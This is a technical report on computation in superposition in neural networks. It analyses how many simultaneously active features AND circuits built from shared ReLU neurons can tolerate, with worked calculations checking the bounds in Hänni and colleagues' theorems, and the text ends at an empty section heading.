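# How many features can be active at once before AND circuits in superposition fail

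## Features, sparsity and the AND task

Computation in superposition is the idea that a layer of a neural network can carry out many more logical operations than it has neurons, because each neuron takes part in many operations at once. This works only when most of the features the network can represent are absent from any one input. As more features are present together, their effects on the shared neurons add up and the operations give wrong results. Researchers have so far only partly answered how many features can be present before this happens and whether language models stay below that limit.

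For each input, a layer of width d produces d numbers, called its activations, which mark a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada" (a token is a word or piece of a word), whose activations in a language model might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and some others. The theory simplifies this by treating every feature as either on (1) or off (0), and the activations as the sum of the directions of the features that are on.

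If there are no more features than dimensions, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small trained networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were on most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly off, it kept more than two features, and their directions overlapped.

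### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. It has three directions in a plane at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two, which measures their overlap, is −½. A readout is a weighted sum of activations that estimates one feature, and here its weights are that feature's direction. The readout then passes through a ReLU, the standard operation in these networks, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

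| Features on | Activations | Three readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is exact. With two active, each is read as ½ instead of its true value of 1, but a threshold below ½ would still separate active features from inactive ones. With three active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when no features are active, so no readout method can distinguish the two cases.

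What spoils the readout is interference, the unwanted contribution of the other active features. For directions of length 1 the readout of feature i is

readout of i = (value of i) + (sum of the overlaps between i and every other active feature).

In a wide layer the overlaps are much smaller than ½. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. Let s be the largest number of features active on one input. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so s of them add up to something of order √(s/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for a single readout. At a width of 1,000, ten active features produce typical interference of about 0.1, and 250 produce about 0.5, halfway between off and on. Errors appear well before 250, because the worst interference among 10,000 readouts is roughly four times the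 typical level. By that rule of thumb, some feature will come out wrong once s reaches about 15.

"Sparse" can mean that each feature is rarely on or that few features are on at once, and the first doesn't imply the second. Shi and colleagues also store two features in a single dimension, the first pointing up and the second down, so that the activation is the first value minus the second. A ReLU on the activation recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both are on, since the activation is then 0 and both appear absent. If each feature is independently on with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs for features that are on 1% of the time. The average error is therefore small when features are rare. But a network with 10,000 such features still has 100 of them on at once for an average input.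 The AND constructions depend on the number of features on at once, which s bounds.

### The AND of every pair

The logical AND of two features is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A layer that had features for "country" and "starts with C" could use their AND to pick out "Canada" and "Chile" but not "France". One ReLU neuron is enough:

x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when both features are off and 0 when only one is on, so the ReLU returns 0 in both cases. When both features are on, the sum is 1 and the ReLU returns 1.

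*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a universal AND task, in which a layer receives m features, at most s of them active at once, and must make the AND of every pair readable from its activations. The straightforward solution gives each pair its own neuron. This requires m(m−1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features and nearly 50 million for 10,000.

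In the plain solution, each neuron receives only two features, so every answer would be right even if all m features were on. The number of active features, s, is limited only when the layer is designed to use fewer neurons, for instance by connecting each one to a random subset of the features and averaging over many neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do. Such a layer relies on the other features in each subset being off most of the time.

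If s features are on, then s(s−1)/2 of the ANDs are true, which is 45 for s = 10 and 4,950 for s = 100. If the next layer took all the ANDs as input, it would have many more active features to compute with. This is part of the reason for a second version of the task, targeted AND, in which the layer computes only a chosen list of pairs. Hänni and colleagues treat the list as a graph, with features as points and a line for each chosen pair, and allow about as many lines as there are features. The output is then about as long as the input, and another layer can compute with it.

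Both tasks measure a network's size by its neurons and don't count the readout weights. Newgas (2025), who trained small networks on universal AND, states in *Compressed Computation* that the matrix that reads out the pairs is very large and stands in for later layers or probes that might use any of the answers. The limited resource is the nonlinear step, which AND requires because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can equal it.

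### How accurate a readout has to be

For an AND to count as computed, some readout has to recover it, and the theory needs a standard for how well. Hänni and colleagues say that a layer represents features linearly with error ε if each feature k has a readout rₖ (a set of weights, plus a constant) such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every feature k and every allowed input x. Here a(x) stands for the activations and fₖ(x) for the true value, 0 or 1. The readout error ε is thus a bound on the largest gap anywhere. If it is below ½, rounding the readout gives the exact answer. The definition is still in use; *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) adopts it unchanged.

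This standard is demanding because it must hold for the worst input. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on a less strict one, the average squared error after a ReLU. The scheme that stores two features in one dimension has a low average error when both features are rare, but it fails the worst-case standard if both can be active at once. These theorems therefore use s where toy models use a probability p.

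A much weaker standard, linear separability, is common elsewhere in the field. A feature is linearly separable if some readout always gives a higher value when the feature is on than when it is off, however small the difference. Suppose the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with coordinates between −1 and 1, where the first feature is on when x₁ is positive and the second is on when x₂ is positive. Both features are linearly separable. Their AND is 1 at (0.001, 0.5) and 0 at (−0.001, 0.5), but a layer with given weights can only increase the distance between two inputs by a limited factor. As the two points get closer together, their outputs become nearly equal, so no readout can return something near 1 for one and near 0 for the other.

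Hänni and colleagues use this square to argue the stronger claim that no layer can make the AND even separable. That seems to be wrong for the square itself, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are on. But the gap between on and off still shrinks to zero, so this output is unsuitable for a later layer that needs a clean 0 or 1.

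Computation tolerates small readout errors much better. Suppose the estimates of x₁ and x₂ are each off by at most ε. Their sum is off by at most 2ε, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is within 2ε of the true AND. The error can double with each further layer. Starting from 0.05, the bound is 0.1 after one layer of ANDs, 0.4 after three and 0.8 after four, where rounding can give the wrong value. Long computations therefore need a way to push the values back towards 0 and 1.

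### Growth rates with a tilde

Most of the results are growth rates. A width of O(g) means that, for large enough problems, the width is at most some constant times g. A tilde, as in Õ(g), means that powers of logarithms are also left out, so g times log m and g times the eighth power of log m are both Õ(g). Õ(m²) and Õ(m) are still very different rates. The symbols Ω and Θ, with or without the tilde, mean "at least this fast" and "at exactly this rate".

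Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed s and inputs that are not themselves in superposition, a width of Õ(1/ε²) is enough for universal AND. The tilde hides a factor of log⁸ m, where m is the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. With ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε² contributes another 100, so the formula taken at face value gives a width of 2.5 trillion neurons. Using one neuron per pair of features would take about 500 billion, a fifth as many. The real requirement may be far lower, since proofs of this kind are often loose, but the growth rate alone is not enough to determine whether a layer of a particular width would work.

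When a theorem holds s fixed while m grows, any dependence on s is also absorbed into the constant. Two theorems with the same Õ bound can therefore allow quite different numbers of active features, and the difference appears only in the proofs.

### From s to L0

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can count directly how many are active. Instead, researchers usually train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the language model's activations. Its encoder turns the d activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Each entry in the list, together with its direction, is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature the network uses. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition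 of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reserves "feature" for a true but unknown property of the data. L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero value on a token. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) notes that researchers typically report L0 as an average over many tokens.

L0 is an obvious but awkward substitute for s. The bound s is a maximum over inputs and counts the network's features, while L0 is usually a mean and counts latents in a dictionary trained afterwards. L0 also depends on choices made by whoever trains the dictionary. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, some kinds of SAE take the target L0 as a direct setting, and others reach it through a penalty that the trainer adjusts.

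Hänni and colleagues' theory assumes a small s, but they thought it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. The field's available estimate of s is L0. The question is whether measured L0 values fall below the limits that the constructions place on s, and whether L0 tracks s closely enough for the comparison to mean much.

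## One layer of shared neurons and how its errors grow

Theorem 1 of Hänni and colleagues describes the simplest layer that makes the AND of every pair of features readable from fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each of the m input features has its own coordinate, which is 1 or 0, so the inputs are not in superposition and all the error comes from pairs sharing the d neurons. Overlapping inputs and further layers would add more errors, so this is the most favorable setting for having many features on at once.

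### How the layer reads a pair

In this layer, each neuron connects to each feature with probability p. A connection has weight 1, a missing connection has weight 0, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If k of a neuron's connected features are on, the neuron outputs ReLU(k − 1), which is 0 when k is 0 or 1 and k − 1 otherwise.

With m = 32,768 and p = 0.05, one such neuron reads about 1,640 features, so an output of 1 could come from any of 1.3 million pairs. The readout for a pair therefore averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both of its features. Each neuron reads both with probability p², so on average p²d neurons read a given pair.

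Suppose "country" and "starts with C" share four neurons, one of which also reads "noun". If only "country" and "starts with C" are on, all four neurons output 1 and the average is 1, as it should be. If "country" and "noun" are on but "starts with C" is off, the neuron that reads "noun" has two active features and outputs 1, so the average is ¼ when the true AND is 0. If all three features are on, that neuron outputs 2 and the average is 1¼ instead of 1.

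Both errors in this example are upward, as is any error for a pair that shares at least one neuron. Apart from the bias, no weight in the layer is negative, so extra active features can only raise a neuron's output. The readout for such a pair is therefore never below the true value, which is 1 for a true AND. The proof only has to limit how far other features raise the readouts.

### The error terms in the proof

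Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d. About log⁴m neurons then read both features in a given pair, about log⁶m/√d read three given features, and about log⁸m/d read four.

These are averages, and the theorem requires them to hold for all pairs at once. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the 2024 post that the paper grew out of, explains why they do. The number of neurons a pair shares follows a binomial distribution, so by the Chernoff bound, the probability that it differs from log⁴m by more than log³m is at most 2·exp(−log²m/3). For m = 32,768 and natural logarithms, each pair shares 11,700 neurons, give or take 1,100, and the probability of falling outside that range is below 10⁻¹⁵. There are 537 million pairs, so almost certainly all of them fall within it.

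With neither feature of the pair on, a shared neuron outputs something only if it also reads at least two other active features. It then reads four particular features, the pair and those two. There are about s² ways to choose two active features, so at most about s²·log⁸m/d neurons misfire. Each outputs at most s. Dividing the total by the log⁴m neurons in the average gives an error of at most about

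s³·log⁴m/d.

If one feature of the pair is on, a single other active feature is enough to make a shared neuron misfire. There are up to s choices for it, so about s·log⁶m/√d neurons can misfire, and the proof again multiplies by the largest output a neuron could have, roughly s. The error comes to about

s²·log²m/√d.

The paper treats this case together with the one where both features are on. When both are on, the neurons output the correct value of 1, plus an excess with the same source and bound.

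The one-on error restricts s more than the error with neither on. Keeping the one-on error below 1 requires s < d^(1/4)/log m, while the other only requires s to stay below about d^(1/3) divided by logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues don't state the d^(1/4) limit. It is implied by the error terms in Theorem 1, which treats s as fixed and doesn't cover how fast s may grow. For a layer with d = 14,336 neurons and m = 32,768, d^(1/4) is about 11 and the natural logarithm of m is about 10, so the limit on s is only about 1.

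### A tighter count

One factor of s in the one-on error is unnecessary. The proof counts how many of the shared neurons each other active feature reaches, then adds up these counts. A neuron that reads three other active features is counted three times, and its false output is also 3, so the sum already equals the total false output. Multiplying it by the largest output of a neuron counts the same thing twice.

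A single shared neuron is simpler to follow. Let K be the number of active features, other than the pair itself, that the neuron reads. Each feature is connected to the neuron with probability p, which gives these averages.

| Features of the pair that are on | Output of a shared neuron | Correct output | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + K | 1 | (s − 2)p |
| One | K | 0 | (s − 1)p |
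| Neither | K − 1, or 0 if K = 0 | 0 | about (sp)²/2 |

*Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned note that condenses the post, gives the same rates, with noise of about sp when one or both features are on and about (sp)² when neither is. All three errors are small if sp is small, that is, if a typical neuron receives input from fewer than one active feature.

Lowering p reduces the errors but also leaves each pair with fewer shared neurons, and a pair with none has no readout. The probability that a given pair shares none is about exp(−p²d). There are about m²/2 pairs, so we can expect every pair to share a neuron only if p²d exceeds about 2 log m, which gives the note's condition p > √(2 log m/d). At this threshold, each pair shares about 2 log m neurons on average, far fewer than the log⁴m in the original proof, which uses a generous p to make the concentration argument easy.

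The limit on s now follows from two requirements. The average false reading (s − 1)p has to stay below 1, so p can be at most about 1/s. The number of shared neurons p²d has to stay well above 1. Putting p = 1/s into the second requirement gives d/s² > 1, or

s < √d.

This improves on d^(1/4), and for 14,336 neurons it raises the limit on s from 11 to 120. But s can't reach that limit, because at s = √d the average false reading is already about 1, the same as a true AND, and a typical pair shares a single neuron. If p is 1/(2s), which makes the average false reading just under ½, and every pair must share a neuron, then s can be at most ½·√(d/(2 log m)), or 13 for this layer. That is almost nine tenths lower than 120, because of a factor of 2 and the logarithm that the asymptotic notation hides.

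Random variation adds error too, because each readout averages over a limited number of neurons. With one feature on, the readout has a standard deviation of about √(s/(pd)). At p = 1/(2s) this is s·√(2/d), so the noise also grows in proportion to s/√d.

The general theorem in the paper's appendix covers the targeted task with a somewhat different design. It gives an output error of the same form, Õ(√(s²/d)), which is s/√d up to logarithmic factors. The √d scaling is therefore not specific to the shortcut above.

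The limit on s is lower for ANDs of more features. For triples, the bias is −2, and the readout averages the p³d neurons that read all three features. With two of the three on, the false reading is still about sp, so p is again at most about 1/s. Since p³d must be greater than 1, this gives s < d^(1/3), or about 24 at a width of 14,336. In general, the limit for an AND of r features is near d^(1/r).

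### A layer of 14,336 neurons

*Computation in Superposition* applies these conditions to a small case with about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them active, and 500 neurons. These sizes come from Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. No value of p works, because it has to be well below 0.05–0.1 to keep false readings low but above 0.18 to give every pair a neuron. At p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs share any neuron.

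A larger layer does better. The figures below use d = 14,336 and m = 32,768, plausible sizes for a layer in a language model with several billion parameters and for a dictionary of its features. They assume that p = 1/(2s) and that a pair counts as true when its readout reaches ¾. They were calculated for this report and do not come from any of the papers. They describe one untuned design, in which the active features are random and every pair has the expected number of shared neurons, and they are not a bound on what a layer of this size could do.

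| s | p | Shared neurons per pair | Average reading with one on | One-on pairs that read as true | False ANDs from these pairs | True ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 143 | 0.40 | 2 in a billion | 0.0003 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 36 | 0.45 | 0.8% | 2,700 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 9 | 0.475 | 14% | 91,000 | 190 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.49 | – | – | 1,225 |

In the row for s = 10, a pair with one feature on has nine other active features that might interfere, and each connects to any given one of the 36 shared neurons with probability 0.05. That makes about 16 stray connections on average, and it takes 27 to bring the readout to ¾. Under a Poisson approximation, which is usual for counts of many unlikely events, there are at least 27 stray connections about 0.8% of the time.

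Even this low error rate produces many false ANDs because there are so many pairs with one feature on. Each of the 10 active features forms a pair with each of the 32,758 inactive ones, for a total of about 328,000 pairs, and 0.8% of them is about 2,700. The layer therefore produces about 60 false ANDs for every true one. The errors appear suddenly as s increases. At s = 5, we would expect a false AND only about once in several thousand inputs.

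At s = 20, the pairs with neither feature on also start to produce many false ANDs. Only about 0.04% of them reach the threshold, but there are 536 million of them, so they add roughly another 200,000 false ANDs. The papers' error terms don't show this, because they bound the error of one readout and don't account for the number of readouts of each kind.

By s = 50 the design also fails by missing true ANDs. A pair of features shares 1.4 neurons on average, and about a quarter of all pairs share none. Those pairs always read 0, so nearly 300 of the 1,225 true ANDs are missing. A pair with exactly one shared neuron reads as true about 39% of the time when only one of its features is on.

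Raising the threshold to just below 1 removes many of these errors and keeps every true AND, since a true AND always gives a reading of at least 1. At s = 10, this cuts the number of false ANDs from 2,700 to about five, but at s = 20 it still leaves about 20,000 from pairs with one feature on. Changing p helps much less, because a standard bound on Poisson tails puts the best value for this threshold near 0.42/s, close to the current 1/(2s). Treating every pair as having the same number of neurons makes the design look slightly better than it is, because pairs with fewer neurons lose more accuracy than pairs with extra neurons gain. With a good threshold, this layer can therefore handle somewhere around 10 active features but not 20, well short of the 120 that the √d rule allowed.

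### Typical inputs and every input

The false-alarm rates above are averages over random sets of active features, but the readout error ε has to cover every input, including the worst case.

The least convenient input is easy to construct. Choose a pair, turn one of its features on, and then, for each shared neuron, turn on some other feature that the neuron reads. Now every shared neuron has at least two active features and outputs at least 1, so the readout is at least 1 although the true AND is 0. This takes no more than one extra feature per shared neuron. A guarantee for every input therefore needs s to be at most about p²d. Since p can be no larger than about 1/s, it follows that s ≤ d/s², or

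s < d^(1/3).

For 14,336 neurons this is 24 instead of 120, again ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. In this design, the √d limit therefore applies to typical inputs, and guaranteeing the result for all inputs requires fewer active features.

In practice, fewer features can break a readout, since some features reach several of the shared neurons. At s = 10, an average feature reaches about two of a pair's 36 neurons, but about ten of the more than 32,000 features reach eight or more. Nine of those, together with one feature of the pair, give a false reading of about 2, which is higher than the usual reading of a true AND. Even at s = 5, where random inputs almost never cause an error, the four worst features raise a typical pair's reading to about 0.84, which is above the ¾ threshold but still below 1.

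None of this contradicts Theorem 1. The derivation in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* requires the errors to be small simultaneously for all pairs and all sets of other active features. When s is fixed, there are only polynomially many such sets (roughly m^s), so the width can grow until the probability of any failure is negligible. When s also grows, the number of sets increases much faster, and the argument no longer applies.

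The appropriate standard depends on the use. A trained network would presumably not need to handle combinations of features that never occur in its data. But the features active in real text are not chosen at random. If "country", "North America" and "noun" tend to appear together and the wiring ignores this, a coincidence in the wiring that is bad for some pair of them will recur every time they do. A trained network might instead arrange its connections around such groups. The random design does not show which of these effects is larger.

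### What a threshold leaves out

The worked example is also lenient in letting whatever reads the layer apply a threshold. A later neuron that sums many ANDs would instead receive the raw readings. At s = 10, a pair with one feature on reads 0.45 on average, so three such pairs would add more to the sum than a single true AND should.

The formula (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, which one of the paper's authors gives in the discussion below *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, is a useful benchmark for the raw readings. Its value is −¼ with both features off, ¼ with one on and ¾ with both on, so it is never more than ¼ away from the true AND. The formula uses no nonlinear neurons, so a layer whose raw readings are off by ¼ or more has not improved on a weighted sum of its inputs, at least for inputs that have their own coordinates.

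By this measure the layer falls short at s = 10, even though nearly all its answers would be usable with a thresholded readout. Subtracting a constant from the readout would lower the 0.45 somewhat, but it would push other readings below 0. Reducing p to 0.011 would bring the average false reading down to 0.1, but a pair would then share only 1.8 neurons on average. At s = 5, reaching 0.1 the same way would leave a pair sharing nine. An average over so few neurons fluctuates too much to stay near 0.1 for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

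If thresholds are not counted, storing features in superposition can be enough even when many are active. Li and colleagues find that, for large s, detecting a conjunction directly from stored features takes no more capacity than recovering the features, and their condition lets s grow almost in proportion to d. But each conjunction then needs its own threshold unit, and the reason for sharing neurons was to avoid one unit per pair. Sharing is worthwhile only if small raw errors matter, and keeping raw errors small is the hardest part of sharing when many features are active.

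### Random weights give the same scaling

The √d limit may apply beyond the crude wiring with weights of 0 and 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with ordinary random initialization, where every weight is an independent Gaussian and the bias is 0, also makes every AND readable. Its width is Õ(1/ε²) for fixed s.

Only the readout is designed. For a given pair of features, it adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are on, weights of the same sign push a neuron's input further from 0 than weights of opposite signs, which partly cancel. The ReLU sets negative inputs to 0, so the added neurons have higher outputs on average than the subtracted ones, and the difference signals the AND. When only one feature or neither is on, the two groups have the same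 average output and the difference is 0, apart from noise.

To make the difference equal 1 when both features are on, the readout multiplies each output by a factor of order √s/d. The size of the noise follows from this. With s features on and weights of variance 1, a neuron's output is typically of order √s. Adding d such outputs with random signs gives about √(sd). Multiplying by √s/d leaves

s/√d,

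the same rate as before. The unsigned note reaches the same kind of estimate from the number of active features and the number of neurons with nonzero outputs.

Every neuron in the random layer reads every feature, so no pair is left without neurons, but the noise affects all pairs alike. By a rough calculation, the typical error of one readout is 0.23 for d = 14,336 and s = 10. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is only about two typical errors above the value for an absent AND (0), so several million of the 537 million pairs would wrongly read as true. In the subset design, pairs with neither feature on, which are almost all pairs, read close to 0.1, with a spread of about 0.06. The subset design is clearly better at this size, although errors grow at the same rate in both designs.

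The post also reports a small experiment that fits the result. The experiment first trained a narrow network on universal AND and on the corresponding task for XOR (exactly one of two features on). It then replaced the first layer's weights with random ones, froze them, and trained only the readouts. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as in the fully trained network. The post calls this evidence weak because it does not settle what readout error should count as success. If the result holds up, a readable AND is not by itself a sign that training put it there.

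### The theorem's own width

Shi and colleagues conclude that the theorem can't yield a practical estimate without an explicit analysis at finite width. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, their factor of 25 billion for a million features falls to 1.3 billion. Either base is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't specify the constant in front. For the 32,768 features of the worked example, log₂⁸m is 2.6 billion, nearly five times the 537 million neurons needed to give each pair of features its own neuron.

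Some of this factor is an artifact of the proof sketch, which combines its two error terms into a single bound of log⁴m/√d, larger than either. The one-on error alone would require a width of only log⁴m/ε², where log₂⁴m is about 158,000 for a million features. However, both formulas leave out s, the number of active features, because the theorem treats it as a constant. If s is not constant, the one-on error as the paper states it requires a width proportional to s⁴, which adds a factor of 10,000 for ten active features. The tighter count replaces s⁴ with s², which reduces that factor to 100.

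The construction's prescribed connection probability, log²m/√d, is unusable at the sizes of real layers. With d = 14,336, m = 32,768 and base-2 logarithms, it is 1.9, too large to be a probability. With natural logarithms it is 0.90, so each neuron would connect to 90% of the features and misfire on almost every input. The value falls to 0.05, the p of the worked example at s = 10, only at a width of about 4.7 million. A reader of the post noticed the same problem in its experiment, where 100 inputs and 100 neurons give a "probability" of 2.12.

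*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* states that it studies the constructions only asymptotically. It adds that if real models do something similar, they probably do it in an importantly different way that keeps the error low at finite width.

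## Superposed inputs and circuits of many layers

Theorem 1 gives every feature its own coordinate, so it leaves out two kinds of noise. If features outnumber dimensions, they already overlap when they reach a layer, so the layer computes from inexact values. Its outputs are also inexact, and they become the next layer's inputs. The noise added at each step depends on s, and a network of many layers seems to allow far fewer active features than storage alone does.

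### Storage alone

Suppose a layer only has to hold features, without computing anything. The worst interference among m readouts is about √(2 ln m) times the typical √(s/d). Keeping it below ½, so that a threshold at ½ reads every feature correctly, requires

s < d/(8 ln m), or equivalently m < e^(d/8s).

*Some costs of superposition* derives the same limit another way, from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on how close to orthogonal a large set of directions can be. The limit includes a logarithm because all m readouts must be right on the same input. A reader objected that two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√d, with no logarithm, which would let s grow almost to d, but that reasoning applies to a single readout.

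The number of storable features is exponential in d/s, so it falls quickly as s rises. At a width of 1,000, the formula allows about 270,000 features with 10 active, 4,200 with 15 and 520 with 20. But 520 features can fit in 1,000 dimensions without overlapping at all, so the formula is only informative when m > d, which at this width means up to about 18 active features.

These figures apply to random sets of active features. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the five that overlap most with a given feature together contribute about 0.54, enough to make it look active when it is off. A guarantee for every set requires s to stay near √(d/(8 ln m)), or about 4 here. Shi and colleagues report the same kind of gap. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in their number, while sparse optimization, which searches for a small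 set of features that explains the activations, needs a width roughly proportional to that number. A neuron in the next layer can't run such a search because it only takes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, so the linear limit is the relevant one for computation.

Interference also limits how finely a feature's value can vary. *Some costs of superposition* points out that the number of levels a readout can distinguish is at most the largest value divided by the noise. If the largest value is 1 and the noise is 0.1, that is about ten levels. Treating features as either on or off is therefore less of a simplification in a crowded layer than it seems.

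### One layer with overlapping inputs

To compute ANDs from overlapping inputs, Hänni and colleagues first estimate every feature with a readout along its own direction. They then pass the estimates to the randomly connected neurons of Theorem 1. Both steps are weighted sums, so a single weight matrix can do both, and the estimates need no neurons of their own.

Superposed inputs add noise. A neuron with connection probability p sums about pm estimates, nearly all for features that are off, and each estimate has an error of order √(s/d). If the signs are random, the errors add up to about √(pms/d). With p = 1/(2s), the value in the worked example for Theorem 1, the noise in every neuron would be √(m/(2d)). At m = 2d this equals 1, as much as an active feature contributes, so that choice of p allows almost no superposition.

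A smaller p reduces the noise. When p is at its lowest useful value, about 1/√d ignoring logarithms, the noise is √(ms)/d^(3/4), and keeping it below 1 requires a width of about (ms)^(2/3). For fixed s, this is the m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract. Theorem 2 covers this case and states a smaller width of Õ(√m/ε²), but its proof sketch omits the error tracking, and the calculation here doesn't give a width that small.

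In the layer with random Gaussian weights, each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the activations, to which only the active features contribute. This avoids the problem because the layer never estimates features one by one. For fixed s, the paper allows m to be any fixed power of d in this design. The error still grows with s, for reasons given in the proof of Theorem 14.

The readout for a pair of features compares neurons where the two features have same-sign weights to neurons where they have opposite-sign weights. A ReLU is linear on either side of its bend at 0, so away from the bend the two features' contributions add, and the comparison cancels them. Having both features on makes a difference beyond the sum of their separate effects only near the bend. The other active features give a neuron an input of typical size √s, so only about one neuron in √s is close enough to the bend.

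The average signal per neuron therefore falls as 1/√s, while the noise in each neuron's output grows as √s. This accounts for the error of s/√d found earlier for inputs with their own coordinates. With four times as many active features, the signal halves and the noise doubles, so the error is four times as large.

Theorem 14 gives the error as the largest of sμ, √s·ε and √(s/d), where μ is the largest overlap between two feature directions and ε is the error of the input readouts. The last term is too small and should be s/√d. The signal in the proof is of order 1/√s, but the closing lines give the noise as √(s/d) without dividing by that signal. The correction matters only when the feature directions are orthogonal. For inputs in superposition, μ is about 1/√d or more, so the first term is already at least about s/√d and the overall rate doesn't change.

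Another difficulty is that the signal's strength depends on the number of active features. If the readout is scaled for 20 active features and an input has only 5, the signal is twice as strong, and a true AND reads about 2 instead of 1. Theorem 14 avoids this by assuming that all inputs have nearly the same length. For other inputs, Hänni and colleagues propose a two-layer "norm-balancer" that adds a filler vector to short inputs, which works for s up to about √d. The norm-balancer raises the depth from one layer to three, and it gives an input with few active features as much noise as one with s.

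### Computing only the chosen pairs

Deeper circuits rely on targeted AND, which computes the AND of only about m chosen pairs. Theorem 11 covers this task for superposed inputs, with an output error of order s/√d, compared with √(s/d) for storage. The paper attributes the difference to the true ANDs, which can number up to s(s−1)/2 and interfere with one another as stored features do.

In this design, each chosen pair gets its own random set of neurons, which overlaps with the sets of other pairs. Each feature in the pair writes +1 or −1 at random to every neuron in the set, and the readout averages the neurons where both write +1. If every feature belongs to only a few pairs, each set can have about √(d/s) neurons. Other active features reach only a few neurons in each set, so the error is about √(s/d), no worse than for storage.

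A feature that belongs to thousands of pairs would write to enough neurons to disturb much of the layer. The proof therefore splits the list of pairs into more balanced parts and uses smaller sets of about √d/s neurons. One misfiring neuron then changes the average by about s/√d, which is the theorem's error term.

The count of s(s−1)/2 is a worst case, reached only if the list contains every pair of active features. A random list of m pairs would contain about s²/m true ANDs on a random input, which almost always means none. A network would presumably compute ANDs of features that occur together, so the realistic number lies between these extremes.

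Theorem 11 also limits the error ε of the input readouts. Each neuron belongs to the sets of about (m/d)·√(d/s) pairs, and the input errors of those pairs' features add up in it. The construction therefore needs ε²·(m/d)·√(d/s) to be small. The paper prints m·d instead of m/d, which must be a misprint, because m·d would require input errors far below 1/√d, and no code with many more features than dimensions can achieve that.

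### Rounding between layers

When layers of ANDs follow one another directly, the bound on the error can double at each step. An error-correction layer interrupts this growth by replacing noisy feature values with cleaner ones, without computing anything new. The version in Theorem 21 works as follows:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron.
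2. The layer estimates every feature from the incoming activations and adds the estimate, with the appropriate sign, to each of that feature's neurons.
3. Each neuron's total goes through a rounding function that returns the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. The new readout of a feature averages its neurons after undoing the signs.

The rounding function is a staircase built from ReLUs. One step is 3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔), which is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ onward. Four such steps, or eight ReLUs, cover the range from −2 to 2. The staircase is flat within ⅓ of each whole number, so it completely removes noise smaller than ⅓.

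Interference makes the rounding fail when the noise in a neuron exceeds ⅓. Each neuron serves about m/√(sd) features and adds up the errors in all of their estimates. Incoming errors of size ε therefore produce noise of about

ε·√(m/√(sd)).

For this to stay small, ε has to be below about (sd)^(1/4)/√m. Theorem 21 instead gives the limit as d^(1/4)/(√m·s^(1/4)), although the arithmetic in the paper's Lemma 22 puts s^(1/4) in the numerator. The stated condition is stricter than necessary, so the discrepancy doesn't invalidate the theorem, but it makes the layer look more sensitive to s than it is.

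Collisions can cause errors even with perfect inputs. When two active features share a neuron, the neuron's total is −2, 0 or 2, and rounding doesn't change it. When three share a neuron and have the same sign, the total is 3 or −3, and rounding changes it to 2 or −2. An active feature reaches a given neuron with probability 1/√(sd), so the chance that three do is of order (s/d)^(3/2). This affects about s^(3/2)/√d neurons in the layer, which is less than one if s < d^(1/3), as the proof assumes.

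If neither failure is serious, the error in the new readouts is about √(s/d). A correction layer can therefore reduce the s/√d error left by an AND layer by a factor of √s, back to the level of plain storage.

### How wide a deep circuit can be

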